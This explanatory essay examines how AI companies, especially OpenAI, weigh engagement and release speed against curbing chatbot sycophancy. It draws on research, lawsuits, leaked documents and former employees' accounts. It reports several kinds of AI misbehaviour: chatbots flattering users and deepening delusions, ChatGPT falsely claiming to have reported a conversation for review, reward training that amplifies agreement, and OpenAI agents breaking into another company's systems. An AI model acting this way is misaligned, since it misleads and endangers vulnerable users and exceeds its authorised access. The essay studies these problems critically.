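# How AI companies weigh engagement and new releases against reducing harmful chatbot behaviour

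## What companies have to trade off

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. The best-known examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to be useful to talk to. People use them for help with code and spreadsheets, but also to talk about their marriages and private theories. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, according to Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026), an account of an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to The New York Times.

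Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which can do harm when someone is discussing their marriage or a theory of their own. Companies have ways to reduce this tendency, but the work takes staff, computing power and time that could go into the next product, and people may use a chatbot less if it agrees with them less.

### Sycophancy, belief reinforcement and delusional spirals

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good. A sycophantic answer can contradict the user's literal words. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a person who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you". They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average than human respondents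 did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side about half the time.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that some researchers measure sycophancy as agreement with false statements, while others measure it as support for a user's political views or conduct in a quarrel. So a company can improve on one test without improving on another.

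The result may be belief reinforcement, in which the chatbot strengthens what a user already thinks, true or false, without its maker intending it. Suppose a player has to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, and guesses "add two each time". The chatbot says nothing false when it offers 8, 10, 12 as another example, but the player feels surer, even though the real rule might be "any even numbers", which the example also fits.

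A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot carry a false belief further and further from reality. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. He came to believe he had invented mathematics that could break encryption, and he contacted government authorities in the US and Canada to warn them (Michigan Public, *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other*, 2026). When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT replied that this gave him a unique perspective. The conversation ran to 300 hours and more than a million words (Nolan, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, 2025), and lasted about three weeks before answers from Gemini helped Brooks out of the spiral.

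Nobody has a good count of chatbot users who fall into delusional spirals. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. That would be about 560,000 of 800 million users, but it presumably includes many whose illness has nothing to do with a chatbot. There is better evidence on what happens during a spiral. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbot's messages. Because the study selected people who reported harm, this figure can't be generalised to ordinary conversations.

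### Why agreement alone can move a belief

Even someone who isn't gullible could fall for this. For example, a user might give her idea a 5% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19, and think the chatbot agrees twice as readily with true ideas as with false ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, each agreement should double her odds. Her estimate rises to about 10% after one agreement, then to 17%, 30% and 46%. After the fifth, the odds are 32 to 19, or about 63%, and she thinks her idea is probably right.

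Her arithmetic is correct, but the factor of two is wrong. If the chatbot agrees with everything, it is as likely to agree with a false idea as with a true one, so the factor should be one, and she should still be at 5% however many times it agrees.

In February 2026, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a full simulation of this idea in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user considers a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts by giving each a 50% chance. In each round she voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot then privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing to the falsehood. Some of the time it reports one of them at random. The rest of the time it is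 sycophantic and reports whichever evidence, real or invented, will most strongly confirm what she just said. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot is impartial. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became convinced of the falsehood. This happened significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became convinced of the falsehood, and the other half became convinced of the truth for equally bad reasons. The researchers also tested a chatbot that invented evidence at random. It misled people too, but less often at every level, because its errors didn't depend on the user's opinion.

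This first user reasons flawlessly from a wrong assumption, so there are two obvious repairs. One is to stop the chatbot from inventing things. When the researchers did that, spirals became rarer but still increased with sycophancy, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing among true items. In the model, if vaccines are in fact safe, an impartial chatbot shows the user a misleading item in 40% of rounds. A chatbot that picks from two true items to match her opinion that vaccines are dangerous can find a misleading one in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). That is close to the 60% she would expect if vaccines were dangerous, so the true items together look like evidence that they are.

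The other fix is to warn the user, so she knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how much while weighing the evidence. Again the rate fell a great deal but stayed above the impartial baseline, this time when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Within that range, the chatbot is informative often enough to be worth listening to, but she can't tell which replies to discard. Above 50%, the flattery is so blatant that she stops listening. Combining the two fixes didn't remove the effect either. Selected facts misled a warned user more effectively than invented ones, probably because they are harder to detect.

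This is a simulation with numbers chosen to be plausible. Users who start out leaning towards the truth spiral less often, but I don't think the exact settings matter much, because the result shows that even careful people can spiral. It also means that a company can't fully solve the problem with better fact-checking or a warning label, and would have to make the chatbot agree with users less.

People in an experiment behaved much as the theory predicts. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 participants play the number game described above with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The real rule was "even numbers". Among participants who got random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with 5.9% of those who played with the unmodified chatbot. Confidence rose by about 5 points out of 100 with the unmodified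 chatbot and fell by about 57 with the random sequences. The game took most people about five minutes and had no stakes, so the results may not apply to beliefs that people care about.

For those, the closest evidence is *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which used the same kind of logs as Moore and colleagues. It fitted a statistical model to some 390,000 messages from 19 people. The model predicted users' delusional messages much better when it allowed for influence from the chatbot's earlier messages. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. Because deliberately encouraging delusions in an experiment would be unethical, the researchers could only infer influence from the order of events. Something outside the chat, such as a sleepless week, could have affected both the user's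 and the chatbot's messages.

### How a chatbot gets updated

Companies change their chatbots often. In the year to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It had to withdraw one of them, and afterwards published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the usual steps for releasing an update.

The first is post-training, in which engineers take a model already trained on large amounts of text and tune it on examples of good replies. They then have it write replies, score these with a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. One signal may reward correctness, another safety, and another answers that users like. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour, and signals based on users' reactions can make it more likely to agree with users.

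The candidate model then goes through offline tests, which use stored questions and no live users, in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff also talk to it at length and judge whether it feels right, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The model also goes through safety tests, and failing certain ones stops the release. In early 2025, these launch-blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users trying to do direct harm, while tests for invented facts and deception served more to track progress.

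If the candidate passes, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while others keep the old one. It compares thumbs-up clicks, choices between paired replies, and patterns of use, then decides whether to release the new version to everybody. OpenAI has since promised to treat personality and other behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a further step, in which staff run a candidate on realistic conversations before its release.

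A sycophantic model is likely to do well in an A/B test, since the test largely measures whether people like its responses. The 2025 description also includes no step that follows one person through three weeks of conversation, which is how long Brooks's spiral lasted.

### Five scarce things

Prioritisation here means how a company divides scarce resources between reducing harmful behaviour and its other goals. The five resources are staff, computing power, time before a launch, the authority to stop a launch, and the usage the company is willing to forgo. A company can express concern without committing any of them. The chatbot's behaviour is also an imperfect guide to priorities, because a company can put a lot of resources into reducing sycophancy and fail, or do very little and get a good result from a training run by luck.

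Outsiders can see almost none of the five directly. They have to rely on indirect evidence, some of which becomes public only by chance. For example, the document behind Infobae's 15% figure also records that OpenAI's model behaviour group thought ChatGPT's advice could make relationship problems worse, and the public knows this because one employee passed it on.

Staff write the tests, adjust the reward signals and read the complaints. Companies seldom publish how many people do this for any one problem, so outsiders look at resignations and closed teams. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points to OpenAI's dissolution of its "superalignment" team in May 2024. That team's work was only rather loosely related to chatbot behaviour, as it focused on controlling future systems far more capable than ChatGPT, and keeping it might not have changed how ChatGPT talked to Brooks. The replies Brooks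 got from OpenAI's support staff are more relevant. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read them, told Nolan that they were largely generic and included advice on personalisation settings.

How a company divides its computing power is probably the hardest trade-off to see from outside. Training, testing and serving users all draw on the same supply, and a test for delusional spirals uses a lot of it because it has to simulate long conversations, while a mathematics test needs only one answer per question. Outsiders have no evidence of the split unless the company or an insider discloses it.

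Calendar time is a little easier to track because companies' release dates are public, as are the dates of system cards, the documents in which they report their safety tests. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 before publishing the safety report. A late report suggests that a company hurried, but it doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test.

Outsiders get about their clearest view of the power to stop a launch from OpenAI's own account of which tests could block a release and which only tracked progress. That account leaves out the people involved. Three months after the failed update of April 2025, Georgetown Law still listed as open questions who had authorised the update and what score it had needed to pass.

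The conflict is sharpest over usage. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots (one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them) and then choose the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants also trusted sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again. The researchers concluded from this that companies have little reason to make their models less sycophantic.

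That may be too strong, because both studies recorded what people said they wanted after a short trial, and neither counted how many were still using the chatbot months later. Agreement can also hurt a company. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, some over delusions and suicide, and a letter the next month in which 42 state attorneys general demanded safeguards from chatbot developers. A company can run an A/B test to measure whether a less agreeable chatbot loses users, and how many, but outsiders have to guess from experiments like these two.

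## How far to trust former employees, leaked memos and court filings

People who have worked at OpenAI know things about its choices that no experiment can reveal. A few resigned and publicly explained why, and others spoke to reporters anonymously. Lawyers have since used both kinds of account in complaints against the company. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's internal decisions comes from these accounts and complaints.

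A person's statement, like a chatbot's agreement, is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to make it if it were false. In September 2025, after reports of deaths linked to ChatGPT, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, called safety "our highest priority" in a statement to Newsmax (*AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths*, 2025). The chair of almost any company would say that in almost any circumstances, so it should hardly change a reader's view in either direction.

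### Grading a source

Company admissions deserve the most weight, since a company has strong reasons to avoid them. But an admission is evidence only about what it covers, and people who quote one tend to apply it more broadly. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in late April 2025, withdrew it within days, and wrote that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, applies that quotation to GPT-4o as used by Allan Brooks and by Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Raine died about two weeks before the update's release, and Brooks asked his question about pi in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. GPT-4o may well have been sycophantic before and after that update, but showing this requires other evidence, such as the chat logs.

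On-the-record statements from insiders come next. When Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team, left OpenAI in May 2024, he posted that "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said this under his own name, and former colleagues were free to contradict him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. But a named insider is reliable only on what he was in a position to see, and Leike's team was far removed from the people who tuned ChatGPT's personality.

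Leike had also made this complaint in an email to OpenAI's board. He told the directors that the company was putting product and revenue first and AI capabilities second, "with alignment and safety coming third". A memo like this can be better evidence than a public statement by the same person, because he wrote it for readers who could check it and act on it. But whoever passes on a memo chooses which one, and a reporter then chooses which sentences to quote. This email reached the public through The New Yorker, and Florida's lawyers took it from there, with an ellipsis in the middle.

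Accounts from anonymous insiders are harder to assess. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week, and that several employees were dismayed. Several matching accounts are stronger evidence than one if each person saw the events independently, but they amount to a single source if everyone heard about them from the same colleague. Readers can't tell which is the case, though the reporter may know.

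The tests in this example belonged to OpenAI's preparedness team, which looks for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. So even if the account of a hurried launch is entirely true, it doesn't show whether anybody tested GPT-4o for flattery. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that the launch had been stressful for staff but that the company hadn't cut corners.

An allegation in a complaint, the document that starts a civil lawsuit, is weaker evidence still. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Brooks's lawyers allege that OpenAI and Altman designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic, knowing it would cause depression and psychosis in some users. Lawyers usually write a complaint before they have seen the other side's files, so a claim about what a company knew is often something they hope to confirm later. Florida's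 lawyers, for example, claim personal knowledge only of public statements by OpenAI and Altman. They plead everything else "upon information and belief", the standard phrase for what a plaintiff believes but didn't witness. Courts can punish lawyers who make baseless claims, so an allegation has some value as evidence, but not much unless the complaint gives its source.

Commentary is the weakest evidence of what happened. In Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, Matthew Bergman called a group of state lawsuits the most significant coordinated state action ever taken against an AI company. Bergman founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, which has brought its own cases against OpenAI. He may be right about the scale of the suits, but their scale doesn't show whether the states' claims are true.

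These grades are most useful when one source repeats another's claim. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who studied Brooks's chat logs, ran automatic classifiers from OpenAI's work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a sample of the messages. The magazine Toronto Life reported his results, and Florida's lawyers took from it the figures that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. By then "flattered" had replaced a narrower label, which covered messages that affirmed the user's uniqueness. If a newspaper quoted Florida, the figures would look like an attorney general's finding, but they would still be one person's analysis of one conversation. It is a fairly good analysis, because anyone who has the transcript can repeat it.

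### Five former employees

Adler led product safety at OpenAI in 2021 and left late in 2024. He saw how the company wrote safety rules for its early products and how it tested new models. But he left before the April 2025 update and Brooks's spiral, so his account of both rests on public material and the transcript. He still knows from experience what to look for. ChatGPT had told Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI for review. Adler doubted that it could do that, and OpenAI confirmed that it couldn't. Adler draws on his own work when he describes what a company could do to catch a spiral, but he can only infer why OpenAI didn't do it in 2025.

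Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, left OpenAI in May 2024. She had seen the early models and the internal discussion of their risks, including warnings in 2020, and she told The New York Times in 2025 that some of the harm to users had been foreseen. Her account is good evidence that the warnings existed, but because she had already left, she couldn't have seen whether the people who tuned GPT-4o in 2025 knew about them.

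Leike resigned in the same month as Krueger. He saw his own team's struggle for computing power firsthand, and his claim that products came first across the whole company generalises from that. But he was senior enough to deal with the board, so he probably saw more than most researchers did.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned in February 2026 over OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there, working partly on how the company built and priced its models. Unlike Adler, Krueger and Leike, she was on the staff throughout 2025, so she should be a better witness to that year. But in the essay announcing her resignation, she relied on press reports for the claim that OpenAI was already optimising for daily users. She may not have seen this herself, or may not have been free to describe it. Either way, her essay adds no evidence for the claim beyond those reports.

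Ryan Beiermeister, who was also at OpenAI throughout 2025, ran product policy, which sets what people may use ChatGPT for. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversation. The company says the dismissal had nothing to do with any concern she raised, and she disputes the reason it gave. She has first-hand knowledge of the argument over adult mode, but the claim that she was dismissed because of it is an inference from the order of events. Testing it would require the company's personnel records.

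### Why people speak, and why they don't

Unhappy employees are more likely to leave a company, and those who leave on good terms seldom write essays about it. OpenAI employs thousands of people, and these five aren't a random sample. They can establish that a particular warning or argument took place, but not how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

Former employees can have financial reasons to defend OpenAI or to criticise it. Many hold shares in the company, so they lose money if their criticism damages it. That makes their criticism more credible and their silence less reassuring. Leike, on the other hand, joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI partly on its reputation for safety. But he had complained to the board while still running his team, which is a reason to think the new job didn't produce his opinion.

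Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. So the lack of public criticism before then is very weak evidence that leavers were content. In June 2024, in an open letter that Florida's lawyers cite, current and former employees of AI companies asked for a right to warn the public, and some signed anonymously.

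Employees may still fear reprisal. In August 2026 a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after its agents had broken into another AI company's systems. They asked the company to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Current staff have biases too. Those who speak on the record mostly do so with the company's approval, and they have jobs, shares and colleagues to think about. They tend to describe the safeguards that exist now. When the eight states sued in October 2026, the OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri conceded that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections, as Mint reported in *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). In a June 2026 statement that Fortune (2026) printed,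 the company listed a system for estimating users' ages and a ban on advertising that targets children. These specific claims are stronger evidence than Taylor's remark about priorities because outsiders can check them. But they don't address the critics' main charge, which is about how the company weighed safety against speed when it built the products.

Altman said at a TED conference in April 2025 that a company learns to build safe systems by releasing them and improving them "while the stakes are relatively low". If he is right, launching early with imperfect tests can be a way of taking safety seriously, because the company finds faults while they can do little damage. The argument depends on the stakes being low, and on the company hearing about harm and acting on it quickly. Florida's lawyers answer that the stakes were already high, and note that Altman spoke on the day Adam Raine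 died.

### What the plaintiffs allege

A plaintiff who wants to prove that OpenAI put usage before safety has to show what ChatGPT did, what the company knew about it, and why the company let it continue. Chat logs can prove the conduct, but the complaints rely heavily on former employees and the press for their claims about knowledge and motive.

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over their son's death. They allege that the company launched GPT-4o to stay ahead of competitors, although it knew that the model's memory of past conversations, imitation of human empathy and sycophantic validation would endanger vulnerable users without safeguards. According to Carrier Management (2025), they say the launch raised OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion. Even if both figures are right, they alone can't show how much of the increase came from the timing of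 GPT-4o's launch, because OpenAI was doing many other things while its valuation rose.

OpenAI's answer is largely about who caused the death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company blamed Raine's improper use of the chatbot and his breach of its terms, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that he had asked people around him for help in vain. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the boy had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. The chat logs that would help outsiders judge between these accounts remain under seal. Even if OpenAI is right on every point, that doesn't settle whether the company hurried GPT-4o to market.

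Seven more suits followed in November 2025, including one for Brooks. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs, six adults and a teenager, claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. That claim is more specific than a complaint about rushing. A dated warning about sycophancy, sent to someone who could have delayed the launch, would be strong evidence of what the company knew.

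Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and named Altman personally. The state argues that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it, because long conversations supply training data and lead people to buy subscriptions. Its lawyers call sycophancy a feature OpenAI designed to draw users in. They cite a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". They also say that ChatGPT told Brooks he would need a paid subscription to work out his theory properly, and that he bought one at once.

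This evidence does little to prove that OpenAI designed the behaviour. Nobody knows how often a helpful person would say "yes" to the same 47,000 users, many of whom presumably asked reasonable things. By Florida's account the sale to Brooks did happen, but a chatbot that goes along with a man's theory might well recommend a subscription without anyone having planned it. Cheng and colleagues found the habit in 11 models, which fits a by-product of common training methods at least as well as a feature that one company invented. OpenAI could still be at fault if it saw the by-product, measured its effect on usage, and left it in place. That would be a different accusation from Florida's, and probably an easier one to prove.

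Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to a day before a Google release, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. The state's lawyers give no separate source for Altman's role. They next quote an employee who said the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, but the quotation doesn't mention Altman. In a footnote they add, also without a source, that the rushed review led Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, to leave. Leike's public explanation was broader and concerned the company's priorities as a whole.

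On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their suits are better read as eight states endorsing one set of allegations than as eight confirmations of Florida's case. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share the same counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The main allegation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that the company rushed out releases without enough testing, broke a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and used sycophancy and imitated emotion to increase engagement and dependence.

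These are mostly consumer protection claims. Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, contends that OpenAI's reassurances about safety made people trust and rely on ChatGPT more, and that this trust "has driven up ChatGPT's user base and engagement", as Common Dreams quotes him in *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Idaho attributes the engagement to deception, whereas Florida, in its account of sycophancy, attributes it to flattery. A court could accept Idaho's argument without deciding whether anyone at OpenAI wanted a more flattering chatbot.

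Some of the evidence may also be out of date. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Arab News points out that all the states' allegations may concern incidents and findings from before then. The states reply that it's far from clear the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

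California brought its own suit against OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety, according to *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian TV3 report based on AFP. Pusateri answered that the state had singled out OpenAI for a problem that all the major laboratories face. The suit concerns the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so it offers little evidence about whether the company tolerated flattery in ChatGPT.

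### Where the cases stand

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 private California suits in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). His *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) covers the Raines' suit and Brooks's. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

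On 1 December, The San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet, put the number at 33 in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

Other private cases are in federal courts. One concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT had encouraged his paranoid beliefs. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that OpenAI must defend the suit. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026), the judge was deciding whether a similar suit in state court made the federal one unnecessary, and he didn't rule on what ChatGPT had done.

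Survivors and relatives of victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have sued over the alleged gunman's use of ChatGPT. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida in October 2026 to dismiss their claims, and asked again in November after the plaintiffs amended them.

The state suits are at an earlier stage. Bernard and Hendrix expected nine state courts, including Florida's, to consider many of the same claims in parallel, so judges may reach different answers. When Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) wrote about the October suits on 4 December in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, they were still describing allegations.

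### What discovery could show

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit before trial in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. The best example of what it can reveal comes from a case that wasn't about chatbot harm. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company over its move away from being a nonprofit. The case brought out a private diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had asked himself in 2017, "Financially what will take me to $1B?", which he probably wouldn't have told an interviewer.

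At the trial in spring 2026, Tasha McCauley, a former board member, told the jury that the directors had little confidence in the honesty of the information they received. Altman testified that he was an honest and trustworthy business person. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI on 18 May.

The verdict decided Musk's legal claims and doesn't affect the diary's authenticity. But the diary dates from years before ChatGPT existed, and McCauley was describing the board up to November 2023. The trial material that Florida's lawyers selected is about money and candour. It doesn't include the number of people who worked on safety, let alone on how ChatGPT talks to its users. The testimony probably shows, at most, that a board's power to stop a launch is of little use if the board can't rely on what it hears.

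The chatbot cases could produce records that bear directly on sycophancy. For the April 2025 update, the useful records would be the A/B test results, the score the update needed to pass, and the message approving it. A former employee can recall a meeting in which people worried about usage, but a document can show that a manager read on a particular date that the more agreeable version kept more users, and what the manager did next. Lawyers can then ask the manager to explain the document under oath.

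Discovery can also help to establish that something didn't exist, which is hard to do through interviews. Suppose the plaintiffs demand every sycophancy test that OpenAI ran before launching GPT-4o. If the company has to answer formally that it can't find any, that is far stronger evidence than a former researcher's recollection that she never saw one, since she may have worked in a different part of the company.

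The records could also favour OpenAI. If its staff have rejected updates that made the model flatter people, even though those updates would have increased usage, the public would probably never have heard because the updates weren't released. The records are one of the few places where evidence of such decisions could turn up.

State investigators can demand company records before filing a lawsuit. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on how it keeps users engaged and how it deals with sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating constructively. Investigators usually keep such records private unless they go to court, so the states may already know much more than the public.

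Much of this evidence may never come out. Courts can seal records, as they did with the Raine logs. Companies can settle, as Meta did in August 2026, when it agreed to pay $18 billion and ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. Judges can also dismiss cases at the start. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in the Florida State University suits, OpenAI argues ChatGPT is neither a product nor defective. If that argument succeeds, some claims about ChatGPT's design could fail before the plaintiffs see many of the company's files. Swift expects the California litigation to last for years. By the time a jury reads the messages about GPT-4o, OpenAI will have replaced the model many times, and the people who approved it may have left.

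## What the company measures and trains for

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told The New York Times that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley had joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after working at Dropbox and Instacart, to help it build products that make money. "This was controversial at the time," he said of the tracking. OpenAI's researchers had until then judged their systems by how impressive the demonstrations were, and some asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT.

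By April 2025, the share of users who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for OpenAI, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Such measures are common in consumer software, and a company that ignored them might not notice that its product had got worse. But they can also change what a chatbot says without anyone deciding that they should.

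### What the counts reward

A daily active user is anyone who uses the product at least once on a given day. A return rate is the share of users who come back within some period. Allan Brooks's conversation averaged about 14 hours a day for three weeks, but on each of those days he would have counted as one daily active user, the same as someone who asked for a recipe. Habitual use raises both measures, whether the habit is useful or harmful, but long sessions alone do not.

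A count of users can't train a model by itself, because training needs a score for each reply and nobody can tell how much one reply contributed to a user's return days later. Engineers can instead build several candidate models, run A/B tests on them, and keep the one users return to most. If some candidates agree with users more, and users like that, the company will tend to keep the more agreeable models over successive updates, even if nothing in the training rewarded agreement.

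The other way is to train on what individual users do, such as clicking a thumbs-up. OpenAI calls these user signals. In its first post about the failed update of April 2025, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it uses these signals to teach its models its principles of behaviour, and admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### From a click to a reward

In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shifted towards training on users' one-click feedback and away from professional evaluations of replies (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, as printed in Mint). The shift significantly raised engagement on the internal dashboards that tracked daily active users.

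According to the Journal, staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies to the same message and asks which is better. Users saw these comparisons millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained on their choices. The resulting model did little better on reasoning tests, but daily use rose a great deal. Some staff warned that relying too heavily on the method could make the model unsafe.

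If people used the model more although it reasoned no better, they were probably responding to how it answered. The appeal could have been flattery, warmth, clearer formatting or shorter answers, and the dashboards couldn't distinguish between them. The Journal's account also relies on people inside the company and on figures that OpenAI hasn't published.

Before a choice between two replies can train anything, it has to become a number. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each reply a reward r, so that the chance of reply A beating reply B is

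P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Under this formula, the gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that users prefer one reply to the other. If users pick a flattering reply over an honest one 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the flattering reply gets a reward about 0.41 higher.

Training can magnify even a small bias like this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard name for this kind of training. In this version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With the rewards above, each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by 1.5. A model that flattered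 20% of the time before training would flatter 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10, although the users' preference was never stronger than 60 to 40.

Shapira and colleagues also checked whether real reward models, the programs that score replies during training, favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers chose the best-scoring reply from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. A company therefore has to check the reward model on each kind of question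 to know whether further training will make its chatbot more or less sycophantic.

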